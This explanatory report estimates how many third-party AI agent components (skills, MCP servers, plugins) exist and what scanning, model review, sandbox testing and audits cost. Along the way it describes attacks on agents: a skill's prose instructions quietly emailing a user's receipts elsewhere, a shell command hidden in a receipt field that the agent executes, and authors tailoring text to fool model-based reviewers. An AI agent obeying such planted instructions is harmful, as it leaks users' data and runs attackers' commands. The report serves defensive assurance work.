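# The cost of checking third-party AI agent components: who pays, and how much gets checked

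## What are agent components, and what does it mean to check one?

An AI agent is software that reads files, sends email, runs programs and calls online services on a user's behalf, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. A large language model (LLM) reads the user's request and chooses the next action, and a host program carries it out. Most agents come with a few general abilities, and users can add more by installing third-party *agent components*: skills, plugins, tool servers, or other agents that the first one can call. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) compares component marketplaces to an app store for actions.

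A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) likens writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The server may run on the user's computer or on a machine someone else controls. A *plugin* bundles components together. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one plugin can hold several skills, MCP servers, and "hooks", which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit.

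A *registry* is a list from which users find and install components, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. A *marketplace* is a registry run as a store, whose operator sets rules for listing and may take a fee. Industry usage is looser. In its documentation, Anthropic calls any file that lists plugins and their locations a marketplace, and describes it as "a catalog, not a hosted store".

### One skill, from publication to use

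Suppose a developer named Dana writes a skill called receipt-filer. Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out the standard format, which requires one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Dana tells the agent to open each receipt in the downloads folder, read the merchant, date and total, add a row to the expenses spreadsheet, and file the receipt by month. She also includes a short script that extracts text from PDFs.

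Dana uploads the folder to ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Anyone with an old enough GitHub account can publish there, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* guide. The upload creates a version record that nobody can alter, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. Automated checks run, and the skill gets a public page with its files, install count and scan result.

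Omar, an accountant, finds the page and installs the skill. When his agent starts, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When Omar types "file last week's receipts", the model matches the request to Dana's description, loads the full instructions and follows them, and the host program runs her script on his computer with his privileges. Unless the host restricts it, the script can open any file that Omar can.

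A month later Dana publishes version 1.1, and Omar gets it the next time he runs the update command. Some users don't have to run that command, because Claude Code by default automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces.

### How a component differs from a software package

Registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) have distributed strangers' code for many years, and agent components have the same known problems. They also have new ones, starting with how much of a component is prose. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and found that only 44.3% contained executable code, while the rest were entirely natural language.

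A skill's written instructions can do harm just as its code can. If receipt-filer's instructions include the sentence "email a copy of each receipt to the archive address", the agent will send Omar's receipts to whoever owns that address. Whether this is theft or a backup feature depends on what Dana told her users. For this reason, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues argue in *ClawHub Security Signals* that trust in a skill depends on the relation between its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which it runs. They give the example of a skill that copies meeting notes to local files, using the login session already open on the user's desktop. One scanner gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry judged it clean because the skill's page disclosed all of this and its purpose required it.

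The next difference is authority. According to Anthropic's documentation, "What the plugin runs, it runs as you." Ordinary packages can have wide access too, but a developer writes and reviews the calls into a package, whereas an agent picks the skill itself and builds the command from the user's request and whatever document it is reading. An attacker can then exploit an honest author's small mistake. Suppose an attacker sends Omar a receipt whose merchant field contains a shell command (an instruction to the operating system). If the agent pastes that field into the command that launches Dana's script, the attacker's instruction runs on Omar's machine.

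Li and colleagues tried this kind of attack on 200 skills that their scanner had flagged, using GPT-4o mini as the agent. The planted command ran in 48.5% of them. In nearly all of those cases, the agent's own shell executed the command before the skill started. When the researchers tested the same skills but replaced the shell with a tool that passes arguments as literal text, the share fell to 5.0%. Whether a skill is judged "safe" or "unsafe" therefore depends partly on the host program that runs it, and a registry can't control which host its users choose.

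Whether an attack works also depends on the model. Li and colleagues observed that an LLM sometimes weakened an attack by accident, for instance by cleaning up a city name that contained a hidden command. It stopped doing so when the attacker's text told it to pass the field on unchanged. A different model might clean up less of its input or follow the attacker's instructions more often.

Finally, much of what a component does may depend on things outside its folder. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, traced the dependencies of 1.43 million skills and found that 22.25% relied on external services, 15.48% on software packages and 8.92% on other skills. Of the security-relevant skill dependencies, 60 to 78% entered only through something else that the skill used, so a reviewer who read only the skill would have missed them. External services are the hardest to check.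 If receipt-filer converts currencies through a remote MCP server, the server's operator can change the server's behaviour at any time without changing the skill's version number. The Model Context Protocol allows this by design, since a server's list of tools can change while agents are using it. The protocol's specification advises developers to treat a server's descriptions of its tools as untrusted unless they trust the server.

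### The ladder of checks

*Assurance* is evidence that a component does what its publisher claims and nothing harmful, and also the work of producing that evidence. A *check* is one act of assurance on one version of a component. The types of check, roughly from shallowest to deepest, are publisher identity, automated scan, review by a language model, test in an isolated environment, human audit, certification and continued monitoring. Deeper checks tend to cost more per component.

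*Publisher identity* establishes who is offering the component. The official MCP Registry ties every server's name to a verified GitHub account or internet domain, so only the owner of example.com can publish under that name. The registry stores descriptions of servers and leaves code scanning to others. A verified name helps a great deal in finding who is responsible after something goes wrong, but it is weak evidence about what the component contains. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that included poorly disclosed ways to issue commands through the messaging service Telegram. Someone else can also gain control of an honest publisher's name. Red Hat (2026) points out that installing a plugin means trusting the developer's entire release pipeline.

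*An automated scan* compares the files with lists and patterns, such as the signatures of known malware, package versions with published vulnerabilities, or commands that download a script and immediately run it. It is cheap enough for a registry to run on every upload, and it finds faults that somebody has already described, but it can't interpret what the text means. For example, Li and colleagues used a pattern meant to catch instructions that expose secrets, and it mostly matched security warnings and placeholders. In receipt-filer, a scan would catch a known password stealer in the script but miss the sentence about the archive address.

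*Review by a language model* has a fair chance of catching that sentence, because the model reads prose and code together. ClawHub's reviewing system looks mainly for what OpenClaw's *Security Audits* calls coherence, a match between a skill's name, summary, requested authority and actual content. Filing receipts requires a spreadsheet and a folder, so an outside email address should stand out. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a similar service for business customers, in which Claude reads an uploaded skill or plugin and returns pass, warn or fail, usually within one to two minutes. Anthropic says that a pass means the scan found no sign of deliberate misuse, that the scan will not catch a skill that misbehaves without its author intending harm, and that the service does not cover MCP servers. Review by a language model is also open to manipulation, because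 a component's author writes the text that the model reads and can tailor it to pass.

*A test in an isolated environment* runs the component instead of reading it. The tester installs it in a sandbox, a sealed system with fake credentials and no connection to the outside, and records what happens. Li and colleagues tried to reproduce 40 flagged cases this way, using a harmless payload and counting a success only when a marker appeared in the output. All 21 command-injection and code-injection flaws worked, but none of the 14 vulnerable dependencies did, although each had looked like a legitimate alarm before the test. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox testing the most accurate signal available, but too demanding to run easily across a whole registry. It also misses any behaviour that the test doesn't trigger. For example, if receipt-filer forwards only receipts above $5,000, it will pass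 a test that uses a $12 lunch receipt.

*A human audit* can find that threshold, because a specialist reads every file, follows the dependencies and thinks about how an agent will use them. But specialists still disagree with each other. Two researchers on Li's team, each with more than five years' experience in the field, independently judged the same 848 suspected code flaws. Their agreement was 0.645 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They still disagreed about whether the agent or the person running it sets a particular input, which depends on deployment and may not be clear from the code. An auditor also can't vouch for the next version, or for a remote server whose code outsiders can't read.

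*Certification* means that an organization attests, against a published standard, that a component has passed stated checks. Buyers can then compare components and hold the certifier responsible if something goes wrong. Certification adds no facts about the component beyond what the checks found, so a certificate based on a scan covers only what the scan covered. Certifiers often attach a cryptographic signature, which lets users confirm that the files have not changed since approval. In May 2026, Koc and colleagues described signing on ClawHub as only a proposal.

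*Continued monitoring* begins after installation, when the other checks have ended. Bouzoukas wants every marketplace to be able to show from its own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped, and to have a switch that actually disables a bad component. Monitoring offers the best chance of noticing a remote service that becomes malicious after approval, or a dormant trigger that activates, though usually only after at least one user has encountered the problem.

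A higher level of checking can miss problems that a lower one catches. For example, a tired auditor can overlook a malicious file that a scan would identify in seconds. Even scanners at the same level examine different things, and the three that Koc and colleagues compared seldom flagged the same skills.

### Coverage and depth

*Depth* is how much a check examines and how likely it is to find a fault if one exists. Because of the blind spots described above, depth is meaningful only for a stated kind of fault. A malware scan may be deep for known viruses but very shallow for harmful instructions written in ordinary prose.

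Coverage comes in two forms, and each needs a depth attached to it:

- *Count coverage* is the number of listed components that have had a check of the stated depth, divided by the number listed.
- *Use coverage* is the number of installs (or amount of use) that falls on those components, divided by the total.

Bouzoukas proposes that marketplaces publish a "coverage" figure, meaning the share of extensions with verified publishers and clear disclosures of access. That would be useful to know, but the word "coverage" can mislead, because a marketplace could reach 100% without anyone opening the extensions' scripts.

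A hypothetical store with 10,000 skills and a million installs might scan every skill, test the 200 most popular in a sandbox, and pay for human audits of the top 20.

| Check | Skills checked | Count coverage | Installs on those skills | Use coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | 10,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Isolated test | 200 | 2% | 600,000 | 60% |
| Human audit | 20 | 0.2% | 300,000 | 30% |

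The store can truthfully print "every skill is checked" on its front page, although auditors have read only 20 of the 10,000. The operator has spent the money sensibly, since those 20 account for 30% of installs. But an attacker's new upload joins the 9,800 skills that have only been scanned. If 50 of those carry harmful instructions in plain language, and the scan catches one in ten, 45 stay in the store, marked as having passed.

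Updates reduce coverage at the deeper levels of checking. Li and colleagues found that 43% of all ClawHub skills had released a new version within six months after their first snapshot. At that rate, about 9 of the 20 audited skills would by then have a version that no auditor had seen, and count coverage at audit depth would drop from 0.2% to 0.11%. The scanner runs again on every upload, so the sentence on the front page would still be true.

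## How many components are there, and how many checks will they need?

Count coverage depends on how many components are listed, and published figures run from about 1,400 to 1.6 million. Most of the spread comes from differences in definition, such as whether a count covers skills or MCP servers, and whether it covers a single registry or all of GitHub. Several registries also grew so fast in 2026 that a total is hard to interpret without a date.

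### Skills

ClawHub's size is the best documented. *We Scanned 50,000 Skills*, by the security laboratory of the Chinese company Tencent, gives rounded monthly totals. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the registry's size on 9 March. Xiong and Zhang (2026) crawled the registry in June and July for *After the Party*, and rebuilt a March total from an archive and the creation dates of later listings. Koc and colleagues counted the skills at the end of May, including only the latest public version of each.

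| Date in 2026 | Skills on ClawHub | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | under 2,000 | Tencent |
| 9 March | 18,412 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| 20 March | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| March | over 40,000 | Tencent |
| April | 50,000 | Tencent |
| 31 May | 67,453 | Koc and colleagues |
| 22 June | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
| 14 July | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |

Li and colleagues collected 48,682 skills in March, which brings the number of totals for that month to four. Growth probably explains most of the differences among them. Of the listings still visible in June, 26,229 dated from March, or about 850 a day. The apparent drop between 31 May and 22 June may only reflect different rules about what to include.

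New listings had slowed by summer. Xiong and Zhang compared their June and July crawls, taken 22 days apart, and found that 1,601 of the 65,175 June listings were gone and about 4,500 new ones had appeared. That is roughly 205 new listings a day, a quarter of the March rate, and a net gain of 133 a day.

Counts that go beyond one registry are much larger. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded about 296,000 copies of skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub, and had 238,180 left after removing exact duplicates. Jia and colleagues report that SkillsMP, a site that indexes public skill files on GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June, and that they could still retrieve 87.4% of them.

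The newest skill total is 1,522,971, shown in late September 2026 by the counter on Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, the front page of Skills.sh. On 9 March the site had 86,800. Unusually, nobody submits skills to the site. It adds a skill when somebody installs it with the site's command-line tool and has usage reporting switched on, so the total can include a skill that one person tried once.

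### MCP servers

The low figure of about 1,400 is a count of servers that companies run for outside users. Bloomberry (2026) searched 2 million companies for web addresses of the form mcp.company.com, and found 425 at the end of August 2025 and 1,412 by February 2026. The count leaves out any company that put its server at another address, and nearly all servers by individual developers.

Public directories list far more. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* reports over 21,000 servers on the directory MCP.so and over 23,000 on its rival Glama. Dominion Observatory's *The State of MCP* (2026) merged the major registries, removed duplicates, and had 22,561 servers left on 4 June. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared 17 marketplaces and found 45,340 listings on Baidu's MCP World alone. The largest collection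 is in *MCP-Eco* (2026), for which Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues combined five directories, six package registries and searches of public code, and had 78,302 "candidate" server projects in June. They warn that some candidates are not MCP servers, and they haven't measured how many.

The official MCP Registry grew from 16,548 unique servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. Afsar (2026) counted them in two sweeps of the whole registry, reported in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*.

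### Why the totals differ

Double listing is one cause. Directories copy from the same sources, and *@skills* (2026) describes GitHub repositories that exist mainly to re-host other people's skills. The amount of overlap varies widely. Dominion Observatory found that MCP registries overlap heavily, whereas *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that only 6.3% of the software-engineering skills it collected from four marketplaces appeared in more than one. A merged list can therefore be barely larger than its largest source, or several times as large.

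Dead entries matter more. Holzbauer and colleagues followed the marketplaces' links and found that 21,800 skills were no longer in the linked repositories. Afsar randomly sampled 400 of the official registry's locally run npm servers and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 48.8% responded properly, while 13.3% required credentials and 37.5% failed to start. A few of the failed servers might have started on a second try.

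Remote servers come and go even faster. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 464 servers reachable over the internet in a July scan, and three days later 193 of them were missing. Counts limited to active projects are therefore small. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) kept 2,387 repositories after dropping those with no changes in nine months, unmodified copies, and projects with no working MCP code.

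Public directories also undercount components, because they omit the servers and skills that companies build for their own staff. Nordic APIs thinks the true number of servers in use is "likely much higher" for this reason, but gives no estimate, and there doesn't seem to be a good one. These private components need checking too, although the company that built them is the obvious party to do it.

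The number of components to check depends on who is checking. A registry has to cover everything it lists, including inactive entries, because somebody may revive them. A company needs to check only the components its staff use. An organization needs to check all 1.6 million skills only if it promises its users that it has.

### From components to checks

Because a check covers only one version of a component, a year's checks outnumber its new components:

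yearly checks = new components + updates + forced re-checks

A *forced re-check* is a repeat check needed because a dependency, a remote server's content or the users' language model has changed, even though the component's author has changed nothing.

A registry like ClawHub that starts with 68,000 listings in mid-July 2026 and keeps gaining 133 a day will have about 116,000 after a year, and an average of 92,000 over that year. Jia and colleagues found that 36.6% of skills depend on at least one package, service or other skill. Suppose that each of those skills needs one re-check a year, that authors update each listing once a year, and that the registry has to re-check every listing once a year because of a change of model.

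| Reason for the check | Assumption | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| New components | 205 a day | 75,000 |
| Updates | 1 for each of 92,000 listings | 92,000 |
| Changed dependency or remote content | 1 for each of the 37% that have any | 34,000 |
| New underlying model | 1 for each listing | 92,000 |
| Total | | 293,000 |

That comes to about 800 checks a day, only about a quarter of them for new listings.

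The assumption about updates is probably the shakiest of these, and it looks low. The finding that 43% of ClawHub skills had a new version within six months implies at least 0.86 updates a year per skill, and more if some skills had several. Koc and colleagues recorded 187,423 source artifacts for 67,478 current skills, or 2.8 each, when most of the skills were only a few months old. This only hints at the update rate, because some artifacts may not be separate versions. For MCP servers, *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) traced 515 working servers and found 9,273 versions, about 18 each, under a protocol less than two years old. Those servers had been kept in working order, so the average across a registry must be lower. Afsar cites an 89-day study by Bharti in which only 8.6% of servers had their descriptions rewritten and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes, though code can change while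 its description stays the same.

Many updates are small. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that skill authors mostly refine and complete their instructions. But a registry can't tell whether an update is harmless without examining it, and an attacker adding a malicious sentence has reason to make the update look like a refinement.

New models could also require many more re-checks. AI companies release them several times a year, and checking every listing four times instead of once would raise the total from 293,000 to 569,000. But one check can cover an update, a changed dependency and a new model if they arrive close together. A registry could cap re-checks at 368,000 by re-checking every listing once a quarter, whatever had changed, but a harmful update could then go unchecked for up to three months.

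Remote servers don't fit this scheme well because they can change without notice, so a checker has to choose a schedule instead. In Afsar's August sweep, 12,004 of the official registry's servers were available only as remote services. Checking each one weekly would mean 624,000 checks a year, more than twice the total in the ClawHub example. These checks would have to be automatic and fairly shallow. The share of remote-only servers rose from 42.6% to 49.7% in 39 days.

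### Combinations

The checks described so far cover each component on its own, but users install several, and two harmless components can do harm together. Suppose Omar, the accountant, has installed receipt-filer and a skill that posts a summary of any changed spreadsheet to his team's chat. Both work as described on their pages, but when receipt-filer updates his expenses spreadsheet, the skill shares his expenses with his colleagues.

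A user with 20 components installed has 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs of components, 1,140 groups of three, and just over a million groups of two or more. When one component is updated, 19 of the pairs need checking again. A registry's operator doesn't know which skills people will install together, and ClawHub's 68,096 listings make about 2.3 billion pairs. Testing them all at one pair per second would take more than 70 years.

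Twenty components is a lot. Tencent advises people with more than 20 skills to remove those they seldom use, and a survey cited by Nordic APIs found that most MCP users have between two and seven servers configured. Seven servers make 21 pairs, which a careful company could test for its own staff. A registry could test the pairs it knows are common. All other combinations have to depend on limits in the host program, such as a rule that the agent must ask before it sends a file's contents anywhere. The formula therefore leaves combinations out, because including them would make the total meaningless.

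### Three scenarios to the end of 2028

All three scenarios start from ClawHub's 68,000 listings in mid-July 2026 and run for five half-years, to mid-January 2029. At the July rate, the registry gains about 24,000 listings per half-year. The last column uses the rate from the example above, 2.37 re-checks per listing per year (one for an update, one for a model change, and 0.37 for dependencies). It excludes first checks of new listings.

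| Scenario | Arithmetic | Listings, end of 2028 | Re-checks a year at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth flattens: each half-year's gain is half the last | 68,000 + 24,000 + 12,000 + 6,000 + 3,000 + 1,500 | 114,500 | 271,000 |
| Steady additions: 24,000 every half-year | 68,000 + 5 × 24,000 | 188,000 | 446,000 |
| Repeated doubling: every half-year | 68,000 × 2⁵ | 2,176,000 | 5.2 million |

Today's 68,000 listings would need about 161,000 re-checks a year at the same rate. So the yearly number of re-checks rises by two-thirds even if new uploads almost stop. That number depends on how many components are listed, and it falls only if authors or the registry remove some.

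ClawHub's record suggests that growth in the number of components will level off. Xiong and Zhang found that new listings peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that by May, and work on OpenClaw slowed in June. Public excitement about one agent seems to have driven much of the boom. The next popular agent could start another boom, on ClawHub or elsewhere.

Steady additions fit the official MCP Registry best. If it kept adding 195 servers a day from 22 August, it would hold about 192,000 at the end of 2028, almost the same as the steady figure for ClawHub. But this projects more than two years ahead from 39 days of data, and Afsar says that two snapshots don't make a trend.

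The evidence for repeated doubling comes from indexes that collect skills from GitHub. Skills.sh doubled a little more than four times between March and late September. Jia and colleagues report that public skills increased ninefold in three months. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites crawls in which one marketplace grew from 15,082 listings in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later. Such rates can't last. If SkillsMP grew ninefold every quarter, it would have several hundred thousand skills for every person alive by the end of 2028. If it doubled every six months, it would have about 52 million, which isn't impossible if agents write them. Tencent found an account that had posted 955 skills in three months, almost certainly from templates.

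Some of this growth also comes from indexes finding old repositories and adding their skills as though they were new. Dominion Observatory declined to publish a growth chart because its dates recorded when it had imported each server, not when the server was created.

Published forecasts are little help. Bloomberry's method takes the monthly count of new company-run servers and increases it by 10% a month. Starting from the 301 new servers of February 2026, this gives about 82,700 servers at the end of 2028, more than half the number of dedicated API addresses that Bloomberry found at the same 2 million companies. That total isn't unreasonable, but the 10% doesn't come from the data. Monthly additions rose from 56 in September to 301 in February, an average of 40% a month. At that rate, the method gives 28 million new servers in December 2028 alone, or 14 for each company in the sample, so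 the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. Nordic APIs also reports a survey in which 72% of technical leaders expected to use MCP more, but it covered nearly 100 people and only their own use, so it doesn't give a count either.

For a single registry, it seems most reasonable to budget for a steady rate of additions and treat a leveling-off in the total as the optimistic case. Anyone checking whatever appears on GitHub should plan for the number of components to double at least a few more times.

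### What would shrink the number

Removing duplicates helps when several sites list the same file. It cut the number of copies in Holzbauer and colleagues' collection by about a fifth. It does almost nothing within a single index, since only 0.52% of the SkillsMP files were exact copies. Although 58.73% of those skills share a name with another, their contents nearly always differ. A checker that has already approved one version could examine only the differences, which would save effort on each check but not reduce the number of checks.

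Skipping unused components would save more checks. *Beyond Maliciousness* left unused skills out of its sample because "a skill nobody installs exposes nobody". A registry could likewise delay the deeper checks until a component has its first users, or remove servers that no longer start. But it is hard to tell which components people have stopped using. On ClawHub, the least-downloaded half of listings accounted for 18.79% of downloads, and the median listing had 515, but those downloads may be old, automatic or fake. According to Tencent, the security company Silverfort found in March that anyone could inflate a skill's download count without logging in, and used this to push a test skill with a hidden data leak to the top of the rankings.

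Suppliers may also merge components, which leaves fewer to check. *@skills* points out that a company that used to maintain an MCP server for each agent can now ship one command-line program and one skill that explains it, and these work with every agent that can run commands. But the program still needs a check, and it may be able to do more than the servers it replaced.

Finally, agents may stop installing strangers' components and write their own. If a model can write receipt-filer in a minute, there is little reason to search a registry for it. This would remove the risk that a stranger had planted something harmful, but not the risk of honest mistakes, such as a script that runs a command hidden in a receipt. Finding those mistakes would also take more checks. One good check of Dana's skill serves all 10,000 accountants who install it, but if their agents each wrote a version, all 10,000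 versions would need checking. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of agents that build up their own skill libraries, notes that a single verifier's score can decide whether a new skill enters such a library, whereas a marketplace can draw on moderation and wider evidence of usefulness. The registry would have fewer components to check, and the checking would move to users, most of whom could only ask the agent that wrote the tool to check it.

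## What does it cost to check a component, compared with making it?

Checking a component costs far more than making it only when the check needs a person's attention. A machine can scan a skill for less than a thousandth of what the skill cost to make, while a week of a professional auditor's time can cost hundreds or thousands of times what the skill cost to make. Most of that range comes from the price of human labour, since deeper checks still need people and making simple components now takes almost no human work.

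### The cost of making a skill

According to Anthropic's *A complete guide to building skills for Claude*, somebody who already knows which workflows they want to automate needs about 15 to 30 minutes to build and test a first working skill. Dana, the developer of receipt-filer, might take 20 minutes. At $60 an hour, roughly the median wage of a US security analyst, her time is worth $20. The calculations below use the same rate for all human labour except professional audits. The rate excludes benefits and overheads, which employers also pay for.

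Tokens add little to the cost. *SkillShield* (2026) describes a system that writes security skills for coding agents, using about 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens per skill, which costs $0.10 to $0.50 depending on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the same work would cost $0.80 with it. That brings the total cost of Dana's skill to $20.80.

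An agent can also write a skill without Dana. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, describe an agent that creates a new skill when its existing ones don't suffice, and checks it before adding it to its collection. *SkillGen* (2026) reports an average cost of about $8.20 per skill. Trial runs and checks raise that cost, because its system first attempts the tasks without a skill, then refines the new skill and verifies that it helps. The $8.20 therefore includes a check of the skill's usefulness, but not of its safety.

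The comparisons below therefore use a production cost of $21 for a simple skill that took a person 20 minutes, and $0.80 for one that an agent wrote alone. A large MCP server costs more to make and to check.

### Checks that a machine can do alone

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, timed four static scanners, which apply fixed rules and use no language model, on a 16-core desktop processor. The fastest took 0.05 seconds per skill and the slowest took 25 seconds. If such a machine rents for $0.50 an hour, the slowest scan costs about a third of a cent. With that scanner, checking all 67,453 skills in the dataset released by Koc and colleagues would take about 470 hours and cost $234. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, report a similar speed of 3.5 seconds per skill, but they also had to read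 276 serious findings by hand.

Review by a language model costs more, and the price depends mostly on the model. Yang and colleagues recorded the tokens each reviewing system used and priced them at commercial rates. The last column of this table multiplies some of their results by 67,453.

| Reviewing system and model | Tokens per skill | Cost per skill | Cost for 67,453 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
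| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 11,300 | $0.0004 | $27 |
| AI-Infra-Guard with Qwen3.6 | 306,200 | $0.0047 | $310 |
| skill-scanner with GPT-5.4 | 8,200 | $0.031 | $2,100 |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 49,300 | $0.16 | $10,900 |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 169,500 | $0.55 | $37,300 |

Token use varies because skill-scanner sends the whole skill to the model in one prompt, whereas AI-Infra-Guard has an agent explore the files, audit them and then review its own findings. An operator who wants several passes by a commercial model might budget 20 cents per skill, or about $13,500 for the whole registry, which is less than a security analyst earns in two months.

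More expensive reviews aren't reliably better. Yang and colleagues found that the skill-vetter system was more accurate overall with Qwen3.6, at a tenth of a cent per skill, than with GPT-5.4, at 51 cents. *SkillMutator* (2026) compared two OpenAI models and found that the much more expensive GPT-5.4 caught 86.8% of attacks, while GPT-4o-mini caught only 23.7%. The models' ages may explain the different results, since GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and Qwen3.6 is recent as well as cheap. A registry should therefore test its reviewing system before paying for a more expensive one.

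Testing a skill in an isolated environment requires an agent to use it. *SkillTester* (2026) describes a design in which an agent does the same tasks with and without the skill and then faces a set of security probes. A registry that used ten tasks, each run twice, and ten probes would need 30 runs. In the experiments of *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a run took around 50,000 tokens and cost less than a cent on a small model, or about 4 cents without the provider's discount for cached text. At those prices, 30 runs would cost between 20 cents and $1.10.

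On Claude Fable 5.2, a run of that length would cost about 56 cents if a tenth of the tokens were output and nothing came from the cache. The full test would cost $17 for one component and $1.1 million for the whole registry. A registry can't always save money by testing on the small model, because an attack that fails against that model may work against the one customers use.

Somebody also has to prepare the test environment. Receipt-filer needs only a folder of fake receipts and a spreadsheet, which an agent could generate. A skill that controls a television needs a television or a realistic simulation of one, and a skill for a paid accounting service needs a test account with plausible records. If a person spends an hour preparing the environment, that costs $60, which makes the test more expensive than the skill no matter how cheap the model is.

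### Checks that need people

The written part of a skill doesn't take long to read. Koc and colleagues found that the main file's median length is 3,955 characters (roughly 660 words) for skills that ClawHub judged clean and 5,562 characters (roughly 930 words) for those it judged suspicious. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, that takes three or four minutes. A reviewer looking for harm has to read more slowly and consider what an agent would do with each instruction, so 15 minutes is a more realistic allowance.

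Code takes longer to check. A common rule of thumb is that a careful reviewer can read 200 to 400 lines an hour. If Dana's script has 100 lines, reviewing it takes half an hour at the slower rate. Looking up the script's dependencies and writing down a decision takes another 15 minutes, so the whole review takes an hour and costs $60. A skill without scripts might take half as long.

Reading each of ClawHub's 67,453 skills once, for an hour each, would cost $4 million and occupy 37 full-time reviewers for a year. The 293,000 checks a year calculated earlier for a registry of this size would cost $17.6 million and need 163 reviewers.

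In a professional audit, a firm also tries to break the component, writes a report and puts its reputation behind the findings. Consultancies usually quote by the day, and their prices vary with the firm and the scope. At an assumed $2,000 a day, an audit of a simple skill would cost $2,000 to $10,000 if it took one to five working days.

| Check of one simple skill | Cost | Multiple of a $21 skill | Multiple of an $0.80 skill |
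|---|---|---|---|
| Static scan | up to $0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| Language-model review | $0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Isolated test, fully automatic | $0.20 to $17 | 0.01 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 21 |
| Isolated test with an hour's preparation | $60 to $77 | 3 to 4 | 75 to 96 |
| Human review, one hour | $60 | 3 | 75 |
| Professional audit, one to five days | $2,000 to $10,000 | 96 to 480 | 2,500 to 12,500 |

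Any of the assumptions behind the last three rows could be off by a factor of two or three, but the difference between automated and human checks is much larger than that.

These multiples have risen mainly because components became cheaper to make. Before coding agents, Dana might have spent half a day, worth $240, writing receipt-filer, and an hour's review would have cost a quarter as much. The review still costs $60, but that is now three times the cost of making the skill, or 75 times if an agent wrote it alone.

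A check can be worth buying even when it costs a high multiple of what the component cost to make. If 10,000 accountants use receipt-filer, a $10,000 audit costs $1 for each of them, however little Dana spent on the skill. The multiple matters because someone can have agents write 1,250 skills for $1,000, and reviewing each one for an hour would cost $75,000.

### Blockchain contracts

People who publish blockchain contracts already pay for checks that cost many times more than the code. A blockchain contract, or smart contract, is a program that holds and transfers digital money according to its own rules. A developer can assemble a simple token contract from a standard library in about an hour, for $60 of labour. Audit firms advertise prices from around $5,000 for such a contract to $100,000 or more for a complicated lending system. These are loose market figures from companies that sell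 audits, but by these figures, checking a simple token contract costs about 80 times as much as writing it. That ratio is close to the low end for a professional audit of a skill.

Developers pay for audits because a contract can hold millions of dollars, anyone on the internet can try to take the money, and transfers usually can't be reversed. If a lending system holds $50 million, a $100,000 audit costs 0.2% of the deposits. A free skill like receipt-filer holds no deposits, and its users bear the losses if it is bad.

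Many contracts also stay the same for years after an audit. When a contract changes, its audit goes out of date, as a skill's does. Euler Finance, a lending system, had commissioned several audits before an attacker took about $197 million from it in March 2023. The attacker used a function that the developers had added in a later update.

### The seL4 kernel

A mathematical proof can provide far stronger assurance than an audit. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory and decides what every other program may do. Its developers proved that its C code behaves exactly as formally specified, and a computer program checked every step of the proof. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, in 2009 the proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

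The proof took about 20 person-years. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2, including a prototype in another programming language, so checking took about nine times as much work as making. That is a small multiple for such a deep check, and much lower than the 96 to 480 for an audit of Dana's skill, because the kernel took a lot of work to write.

About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Excluding that work, the multiple falls to five. The team expected a second kernel to take about 6 person-years to prove, a multiple of around three. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives a figure of 12 person-years, or $350 per line of code, and calls this too expensive for most systems.

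Changes to the kernel also required a lot of proof work. One new system call took a day to design and write, and the team then needed up to a week to adjust the proof. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but interacted with much of the rest, so re-proving the kernel took about a person-year.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

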